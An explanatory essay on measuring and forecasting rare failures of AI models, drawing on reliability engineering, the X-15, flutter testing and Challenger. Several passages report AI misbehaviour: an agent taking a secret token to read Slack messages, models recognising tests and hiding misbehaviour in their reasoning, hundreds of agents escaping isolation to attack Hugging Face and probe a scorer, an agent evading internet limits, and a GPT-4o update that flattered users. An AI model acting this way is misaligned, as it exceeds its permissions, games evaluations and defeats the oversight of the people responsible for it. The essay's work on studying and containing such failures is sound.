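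Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They used an OpenAI model to judge the replies, and acknowledge that it might favour models trained to follow similar rules. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Forecasts published since

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that about 56 in 100,000 replies would break the company's harassment policy before any filters acted on them. OpenAI warned that the method was experimental and sometimes had significant biases.

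OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explains that the company had changed its replay system so much that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use. The new forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, was 8.6 per 100,000, 85% lower than the GPT-5.5 forecast. Most of that difference must come from the measurement, because OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it replayed both models through the new system. A developer that wants to learn from its forecasts has to keep the old replay software and graders working until it has compared those forecasts with real use.

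When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. The company forecast that Sol would produce about 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer harmful replies about mental health. It used a lenient statistical test that gives, on average, one false alarm for every ten behaviours that have not changed. Either difference could therefore be due to chance.

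For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol on the same tasks. Serious flags marked behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

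The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but there are two reasons to doubt that Astra is really twice as safe. First, Astra may have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI still found 57% fewer serious flags for Astra after leaving out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, but a model may recognise a test without writing it down. Second, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and its own tests showed that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, so Astra may have misbehaved in some cases without being flagged.

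### What the replay leaves out

The method uses the same grader for the predicted and realised rates, so the grader's mistakes affect both. If it misses half of all lies, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 may match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate is 20. People therefore need to check samples of the replies that the grader passed as well as those it flagged.

A replay also cannot show what a model will do with abilities that its predecessor lacked, such as sending email. Williams and colleagues studied similar models used in similar ways, and they warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. A developer can replay past conversations and write tests for the new abilities, but those tests will again depend on somebody's guess about how people will use the model.

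OpenAI's researchers developed the method, chose the behaviours, ran the graders and scored the forecasts, all for their own company's models. Their work deserves to be taken seriously because they registered their predictions, published a comparison in which their method did worse, and corrected an error that had favoured them. An outside auditor with access to the private conversations could still check things that readers of the paper cannot, such as whether the grader's labels are right.

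Finally, the replay can measure only behaviour that is common enough to appear in it. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A disastrous reply that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of a million, so developers still have to look for such failures using prompts designed to provoke them.

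## Calculating how much testing a claim about rare failures needs

When a test finds no failures, engineers can use the number of trials to calculate the highest failure rate the machine could plausibly have. The test does not prove that the machine never fails.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a machine has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one does not change the chance of failure in the next. The machine survives one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a long run without failures would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would give such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

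(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, this 95% upper limit is 0.3%, or about one in 330. The true rate may be much lower, since a machine that never fails would produce the same limit. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need nearly 1,600 trials in total, with no other failures, to bring it back to 0.3%. Engineers can count hours instead of trials if the chance of failure stays the same from hour to hour.

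### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known reliability target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Showing by testing alone that a design meets this target would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. One unit running day and night would need about 340,000 years, and 1,000 units would need about 340.

The target is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems that could fail.

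Software does not wear out, but a fault in it can stay hidden until an unusual input triggers it, so failures still arrive unpredictably. In a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

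Engineers can try to save time by fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the falling failure rate forward. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six programs and found that, even if the trend continued perfectly, the last bug engineers had to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. They found one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and run quickly in tests. A system that receives one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second to test each one, would take about 1.3 years. This exception doesn't cover flight-control software, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

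Littlewood and Strigini asked how much other evidence could help. If an engineer knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, their formula gives the chance that it will survive another t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of running for as long again. In the simplest version of the calculation, earlier evidence counts as extra hours of testing. Suppose engineers have tested a system for 1,000 hours and judge their experience with similar systems to be worth another 9,000. They can then expect an even chance of 10,000 more hours without failure. That is ten times as long as the tests alone would support, but still far short of a billion hours.

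A strong enough prior belief about a system's reliability can lead an engineer to any conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an engineer would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test without failures to conclude afterwards that the system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineer already put the chance at 46%, and the test raised it to 50%. Nearly all the confidence came from the prior belief, which would itself need good evidence.

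A development method's good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a method has produced sufficiently reliable software in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance is about 92%.

Both papers concluded that engineers might build software this reliable but could not demonstrate its reliability with any practical amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the surrounding system so that it did not need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines, for instance, did not allow anyone to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support a claim of that rate. The guidelines for airliner software set no numerical failure rate, and aviation relies heavily on its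 experience of similar designs.

### Multiplying failure rates

Engineers who claim one failure in a billion hours have usually calculated it from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. Suppose an aircraft has two computers and can fly with either. Each fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that engineers can confirm in little more than a year by running 30 of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that both computers fail in the same hour is

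1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

Now suppose that 1% of each computer's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as overheating in the compartment they share. Both computers then fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as engineers would calculate by multiplying the two failure probabilities. Preventing the other 99% of failures would hardly help, because almost every double failure comes from the shared cause. Tests would probably not reveal the error in the calculation, because, as Butler and Finelli point out, engineers could run a system with this rate of double failures for 100 years and most likely never see one.

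Engineers can isolate computers from each other by putting them in separate boxes with separate power supplies and shielding them from interference. They have tried something similar with software by asking separate teams to write programs for the same task and having the programs vote. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

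One reason separately written programs fail together is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, so multiplying their rates predicts a double failure once in a million inputs. The real rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or once in 10,000. This can happen even if the teams worked entirely separately and made no mistake in common. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* finds clear evidence that writing several versions brings some improvement over a single version. But engineers cannot calculate the size of that improvement by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

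### Rare failures of AI models

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of conversations at once. But popular models also have a great many conversations in use. If a model fails once in 10 million conversations, a billion conversations will contain about 100 failures. The chance that the failure will appear at least once in a test of a million conversations is

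1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

To rule out a failure rate of one in 10 million at the 95% level, the developer would need about 30 million conversations without a failure. If the automatic grader catches only half of the failures, the developer would need 60 million. Running that many tests may be affordable for short chats, but hardly for coding tasks that take hours. Failures at this rate are far too rare for OpenAI's deployment simulation to detect.

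Testers can learn more from each prompt by running it repeatedly, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens partly at random and the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

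### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A developer can use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. They tracked how this probability rose among the most dangerous prompts in a small sample, then extended the trend to a larger number of prompts.

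Let p be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers converted it to a score,

s = −ln(−ln p)

and assumed that, among the highest scores,

ln(1/n) = as + b

where a and b are constants. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions, though not for all.

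The logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 1%, and one in 100,000 will exceed 10%. The developer could have asked each of the 1,000 prompts once, seen no failures, and still had good reason to expect failures among 100,000 prompts.

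To test the extreme-value method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much worse. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts in the sample, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

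The difference was greater when the researchers forecast how many prompts would pass danger thresholds so high that a sample would contain fewer than one such prompt on average. The extreme-value forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 6 or 7, and the bell-curve forecasts by a factor of 2,000 or more, which shows that a curve can describe ordinary prompts well and still predict the worst ones very poorly.

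To save computing, the researchers usually measured the probability of one harmful answer, although a model can give dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers and looked for a telling keyword. In that test, they predicted whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct. They also usefully forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, but such answers may not match what a model does in real work.

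The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion would have to extend the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this would require only slightly more extrapolation, but nobody has tested it. Ten points are also few for fitting a line, and the sample may contain no prompts of the most dangerous kind.

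### Sampling risky cases more often

Developers can reduce the number of trials by testing risky cases more often than they occur in use, then giving those results less weight to compensate. Suppose 1% of an AI agent's tasks involve a tool that breaks down, and the developer expects most misbehaviour there. The developer tests the agent on 100,000 of these tasks and 100,000 ordinary ones. If the agent fails 30 of the broken-tool tasks, those failures add 0.03% × 1%, or 3 failures per million tasks, to the overall rate. A test of 200,000 tasks sampled as they occur in use would include only about 2,000 with a broken tool, and would probably show one failure or none from them.

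But the ordinary tasks still limit what the developer can claim. With no failures in 100,000 ordinary tasks, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is about 30 per million, so they could add about ten times as much to the overall rate as the risky group does. Weighting improves the estimate of the failures the developer expects, but it does not rule out failures elsewhere. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a way to find failure-prone inputs automatically from a small number of trials. For models that erred on roughly 0.1% to 0.01% of inputs, the resulting estimates had standard errors of about 1% of the error rate.

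Testers can also weight a model's answers, a method called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a pattern of internal activity associated with harmful answers. They collected answers from a version adjusted in this way and calculated

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of answers, and h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The real model gives answer x with probability p(x), and the unsafe version gives it with probability q(x). Suppose the real model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer, and the unsafe version has a 1 in 10 chance. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. If each of these has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate is 50/1,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the real model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

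In tests on five fairly small models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. It also let the researchers study how wording affects risk, using 309 harmful requests that another model rephrased in 25 ways each without trying to trick the target. One request to Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer in its original wording and a 19% chance in another. Forecasts based on 30% of the rephrased requests predicted the worst cases among the rest well. The new method therefore supplied the efficient measurements that Jones and colleagues' method had lacked. However, the tests covered only single replies, and outsiders cannot make the unsafe version without access to the model's weights.

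*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that importance sampling can fail badly if the unsafe version misbehaves differently from the real model. Suppose the real model also gives a second kind of harmful answer once in 10,000 times, but the unsafe version gives it only once in a million. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version will almost certainly not include the second kind, so the estimate will be half the true rate. If the sample does include it once, its weight of 100 will push the estimate above 20%.

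Methods that search for dangerous prompts may likewise find none and return an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens with the rarest failures. A developer should treat such an estimate as a sign that the search failed.

More recent methods don't need an unsafe version of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original model to start many answers and shift computing towards the beginnings that look most likely to end badly.

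In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, they find the most severe tenth of cases, generate more cases at least that severe, and repeat. Multiplying the probabilities of six such stages gives one in a million. The stages need not be independent, because each probability is conditional on reaching the stage before. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations, but for these models it measured only excessively long answers. The prompts were artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

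### Users, copies and watched models

All these calculations rely on conditions in use matching those in the test, but users can change those conditions by learning from one another. Suppose a model fails once in 10 million conversations, or about 100 times in a billion. Then someone discovers a wording that causes the failure one time in five, and 10,000 people each try it once. That adds another 2,000 failures, although the model has not changed. Jones and colleagues assume that users will not adapt like this, and suggest repeating the forecast during deployment with recent prompts.

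Some situations may also make every copy of a model fail, and repeating other prompts will not reveal them. If a developer tests 30,000 prompts 1,000 times each, it collects 30 million answers but covers only 30,000 different situations. If the test finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the share of situations that make every copy fail is about 1 in 10,000, no matter how many times the developer repeats each prompt.

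Shared mistakes weaken safeguards too. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, and a copy of it, used as a monitor, misses 1% of misbehaviour in general tests. Multiplying the two rates gives one unnoticed failure in a million conversations. But if whatever misled the model also misleads its copy half the time, the figure is one in 20,000. The developer needs to measure how often the monitor misses this model's failures, and a monitor built from a different model may do better.

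The zero-failure bound is least reliable when a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Suppose a model passes 30 million trials but recognises 99% of them as tests. Only the other 300,000 are evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. Even this limit may be too low, because the model may have recognised some of those 300,000 trials as tests without writing that it had.

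## Widening use in steps and acting on anomalies

However well engineers test a machine, some of their predictions about it will be wrong. They can limit the harm by widening its use a little at a time, as test pilots do in envelope expansion. The envelope is the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres within which pilots may fly an aircraft, and expanding it takes four steps:

1. Engineers predict what the instruments will show under slightly harder conditions, and decide how large a difference would make them stop.
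2. A pilot flies to those conditions and no further.
3. The engineers compare the measurements with the prediction.
4. If the two agree, the engineers use the new data to predict the next step. If not, they hold the aircraft at safer conditions until they can explain the difference.

### The X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried up and released. *Mission Planning and Operational Procedures for the X-15 Airplane* (Hoey and Day, 1962) explains that its engineers planned each flight to go slightly faster or higher than the last. Pilots first rehearsed the flight on a simulator with real control hardware, where they practised handling engine and instrument failures. For risky flights, the engineers set the simulated stability to the worst combination of errors they thought possible. They also chose routes that always kept the pilot within gliding distance of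 a dry lake bed.

On speed flights, pilots followed much the same path each time and often just ran the engine slightly longer, so the engineers could extrapolate temperatures directly from one flight to the next. After a flight, the engineers put the actual thrust and angles into the simulator and compared the simulated flight with the real one. By late 1961 they had needed to correct only the simulator's values for the aircraft's weight and the engine's burning time.

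The problems came from effects that nobody had predicted. At Mach 3.3 the canopy lifted and hot air burned the cockpit seal. At Mach 3.8 the system meant to steady the aircraft shook it severely. Heat buckled the side panels at Mach 4.2 and the skin of the wing's front edge at about Mach 5. At Mach 5.3 hot air leaked past the nose-wheel door. Engineers corrected these faults without much delay to the programme. Hoey and Day thought that any of them could have caused major damage, and possibly the loss of the aircraft, if the first flight had gone straight to maximum speed or height. Flying in steps can therefore expose failures that nobody predicted, as long as the first signs are mild.

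But completing the expansion does not make every later flight safe. The X-15 programme's only death came on Flight 191 in 1967, according to Jenkins's *Hypersonics Before the Shuttle* (2000). Michael Adams lost control of the aircraft at a height that other pilots had already exceeded.

### Flutter tests

Engineers use the same procedure to check aircraft for flutter, the kind of wind-driven vibration that twisted the Tacoma Narrows Bridge apart. They shake the aircraft in flight and measure the damping, or how quickly the vibration dies away. At zero damping, the vibration no longer dies away. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes how engineers extend the trend in damping to decide whether the next speed is safe.

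Suppose the damping is 0.10 at 320 knots and 0.08 at 340. A straight line through these points predicts 0.06 at 360 knots and zero at 420. If the measurement at 360 is 0.05 instead, the line through the last two points reaches zero at 393 knots. This small difference from the prediction lowers the expected flutter speed by 27 knots. Tech Briefs gives the usual margin as 15%, so the limit for ordinary flying would fall from 357 knots to 334.

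This worked for a KC-135 tanker fitted with upturned wingtips. Two vibrations began to combine as the aircraft flew faster, and their damping fell gradually enough for the engineers to stop in time.

A flutter test also has to shake the aircraft hard enough to set off any flutter. In a 1950s test, a pilot jerked the rudder without causing flutter, but small rockets fixed to the aircraft caused it at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986 a Transavia PL12 passed its flutter test, but its rudder and tail booms later shook violently when a pilot flew it in rough weather.

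Envelope expansion works only if failure approaches gradually and the early steps are survivable. Kehoe warns that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. Suppose engineers test every 20 knots, but damping starts to fall only 5 knots before flutter. A test point will fall within those 5 knots only one time in four. Otherwise, damping will be normal at one test point and flutter will start before the next. A fault that grows unseen, like the fatigue cracks that tore open Aloha Airlines Flight 243 in 1988, is just as hard to catch this way. NASA could not divide the Space Shuttle's first trip to orbit into smaller steps.

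### The Challenger O-rings

The Shuttle's engineers had years of warning about the joints in its booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint and putty to keep the burning gas away from them. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) shows that neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, pressure opened the joint, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design unacceptable, but Thiokol did not think the opening would cause significant problems, and NASA kept the joint.

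NASA initially expected no damage to the rings, but on the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. After more damage in 1984, NASA was deciding how much to allow. It relied on a calculation that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and on a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, a margin of less than 6%.

The leak check before each launch was making the damage more common. Technicians pumped air between the rings, and the air could blow holes in the putty through which hot gas later reached the rings. NASA raised the air pressure twice because putty could hide a leak at lower pressures. In the rocket nozzle joints, damage occurred on 12% of flights before the first increase, 56% after it and 88% after the second.

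In January 1985 a Shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest yet. Hot gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments, and in one of them it also heated the second ring. Thiokol told NASA that cold made this more likely, but called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". The company then tested how well a squeezed ring followed the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

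The clearest reason to stop came in June 1985, when engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a *launch constraint*, which required NASA to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He then waived the constraint for every later flight. Mulloy believed the leak check had missed a faulty ring because the pressure was too low, and that the higher pressure by then in use would catch such a fault. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told him that the result should also have made him doubt the calculation for the joints between segments.

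### The launch decision

In a teleconference on 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the rings might not seal in the cold and recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F. Marshall's managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, records that the engineers had been discussing the joints for years. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference.

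The joints were at about 31°F at launch, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. A joint in the right booster leaked, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers had mostly compared flights with damage, which occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission later plotted the undamaged flights beside them, and the pattern was much clearer. The table counts damage to joints between segments and omits one flight whose boosters sank.

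| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because all four also flew after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure in these joints. Six of the 15 flights after that change had damage, and the same calculation for those 15 alone gives about 1 in 90.

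Even with this table, no one could have predicted what would happen at 31°F. Under the rules of envelope expansion, that gap in the evidence was a reason to wait, because no flight had come within 20 degrees of that temperature and the laboratory results got worse as the rings got colder. Marshall's managers instead treated the gap as a weakness in the engineers' case.

NASA's people also disagreed about the overall danger. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, collected estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. The 24 earlier flights were too few to support the managers' figure. By the zero-failure calculation, the 95% upper limit on the chance of loss per flight was about 12%. If the engineers' figure was right, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79%, so the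 record was hardly evidence against it. NASA eventually launched 135 Shuttle flights and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed the launch was safe. Each time engineers found damage, they analysed it, decided that the joint would still work and from then on expected that much damage. The next case then looked like a small change from the last. Vaughan called this *normalization of deviance*. Schedule pressure encouraged it, as did the division of information among many offices, which left few people able to see the whole record.

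Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that Vaughan made too much of culture and too little of power. Engineers told their managers not to launch, and the managers overruled them. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol had written in July 1985 that the failure of a joint between segments could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", so not everyone had come to see the danger as normal. The Commission also blamed management more directly than Vaughan did, and found that NASA had played down the problem in briefings and reports.

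Another difficulty is that engineers have to accept some anomalies, or complicated machines would never fly, and most of those they accept do not end in disaster. Vaughan's account describes how people came to accept the O-ring damage, but that account alone would not have helped someone in 1985 tell a dangerous anomaly from a harmless one.

Vaughan's explanation fits the years from 1981 to 1985 better than it fits the night before the launch, where Perrow's objection is strong. The loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003 makes her explanation more convincing. Foam had often broken off the fuel tank and caused minor damage, and managers came to assume the Shuttle could withstand it. Then a piece made a hole in Columbia's wing. The investigators called this normalization of deviance, in a passage Shields quotes in *The Epistemic Value of Cautionary Tales*. They did not reach that view independently,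 because Vaughan had joined the investigation.

### Releasing AI models in stages

AI developers also widen use in steps. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months and looked for misuse before releasing the largest. Developers now more often release one model to a growing number of people, starting with their own staff and selected customers. They can also give the model few tools and short tasks at first, then more tools and longer tasks later.

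Early stages are useful only if somebody measures what happens in them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes continuously monitoring released systems for violations of set limits, while allowing for statistical uncertainty. Finding rare failures this way takes time, even with many users. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, and a full release would bring 100 million conversations a day. A release to 1% of users would produce about one case a day. If reviewers find a tenth of the cases, they will wait ten days on average for the first.

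Staged release only partly meets the two conditions for envelope expansion. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within a day, so many early mistakes are survivable, but it cannot recall weights that it has published. Failure may also come suddenly, since a model can behave quite differently once it has a new tool or works with a hundred copies of itself. If the first users are selected customers who do careful work, they may put as little strain on the model as the pilot's rudder put on the aircraft in the 1950s.

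### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company expected several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to make the model more helpful. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update passed its automatic tests and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the test results and user feedback were good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery, although it had written guidelines against flattery and researchers had measured models' tendency to flatter since 2022.

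Users soon noticed that the model praised bad ideas and encouraged harmful decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

The trial with users was a sensible early step, but it tested whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked. The trial was therefore likely to favour flattery for the same reason the training did. The only warning that didn't depend on what users liked was the expert testers' unease, which was not quantified. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems of this kind even when the statistics look good.

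### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. Between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the incident independently, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. It judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

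The evaluation relied on a prediction that the isolation would hold, which was wrong. The behaviour was less surprising, because researchers had warned for years that systems trained to score well might look for ways around the task. Nobody seems to have predicted that hundreds of agents would do this together by attacking another company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

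An agent that can operate computers may reach real ones during an evaluation if its isolation fails. The test can therefore expose people to the model, although developers tend to think of evaluation as coming before any exposure. In that case, the developer should apply envelope expansion to the test itself. The developer could start with one agent and harmless tasks, check that the isolation holds, and then increase the number of agents, their tools and their running time in separate steps. The test would also need an alarm that stopped it within minutes of any outside contact, because the next step is safe only if somebody has seen the result of the last one.

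### GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had presumably expected it to pass, since it had planned the release. This time the company found the problem in its own tests and acted on it before release.

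Earlier that month, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run had got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. These decisions delayed the company's work and probably cost it money, which is some evidence that it had not come to accept such behaviour as normal. But the escape also shows that any changes OpenAI had made since July were not enough to contain every agent. Cancelling a public release removes only part of the danger when agents can cause harm during training.

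A press report is weak evidence about how OpenAI made the decision. To tell whether the company followed a firm rule or made a nervous last-minute judgement, an outsider would need to know what failure rate it had decided in advance to accept and how far the model had exceeded it.

### Normalization of deviance at AI companies

Some researchers believe that AI companies are already drifting as NASA did. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares these companies with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. It identifies four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, organisational barriers to information, and weakening independent oversight. It argues that all four are present in AI development.

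Part of this is well supported. AI companies do compete to release models, and they largely write and enforce their own safety policies. The paper's argument that past success doesn't prove safety is also sound, since the Shuttle completed 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. Similarly, an AI model that has caused no disaster may be safe, or its users may not yet have met the conditions in which it fails.

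The claim that drift is under way rests mainly on analogy. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who have left AI companies, changes to safety policies and the gap between test scores and real behaviour. They acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun" and that companies learning from experience could produce the same evidence. They chose three organisations that suffered disasters, so the cases can show how drift happens but not how often similar organisations avoid disaster. To estimate that, someone would have to study companies that faced the same pressures and had no accident.

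The paper also cites the Hugging Face intrusion as a sign that its concerns are no longer hypothetical. The intrusion shows that agents can escape an evaluation and do damage. To show normalization of deviance, an investigator would also need evidence that OpenAI's staff had seen smaller, earlier escapes and come to accept them. The Commission had that kind of flight-by-flight evidence about the O-rings.

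Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to test their claim. Changes to companies' safety policies should follow new safety information if the companies are learning, but should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive over time if they are drifting. Researchers could check this against published policies, though a competitor's release and a new safety finding may come in the same week, making it hard to tell which one prompted a change. Internal records of anomalies would be better evidence, particularly if they showed what staff had predicted and whether the company moved the limit after a model exceeded it.

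### Stopping rules

A limit is harder to change if people set it before they see the result. Suppose a developer is about to give an agent to its first customers and predicts 5 unauthorised actions in every 100,000 tasks, or 10 in the first 200,000. It decides beforehand to stop the release if the count reaches 20 within those tasks. If the prediction is right and the actions occur independently, the rule will stop the release by chance only about once in 300 times. If the true rate is three times as high, the rule will stop it about 98% of the time. For something as serious as contact with another company's computers, a single case should be enough to stop the release.

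The rule also needs to cover surprises that do no harm. NASA had calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches. If it had agreed to stop flying whenever a ring exceeded that figure, it would have grounded the Shuttle in June 1985, seven months before the accident. The second ring had held that time, so NASA could have investigated before anyone died.

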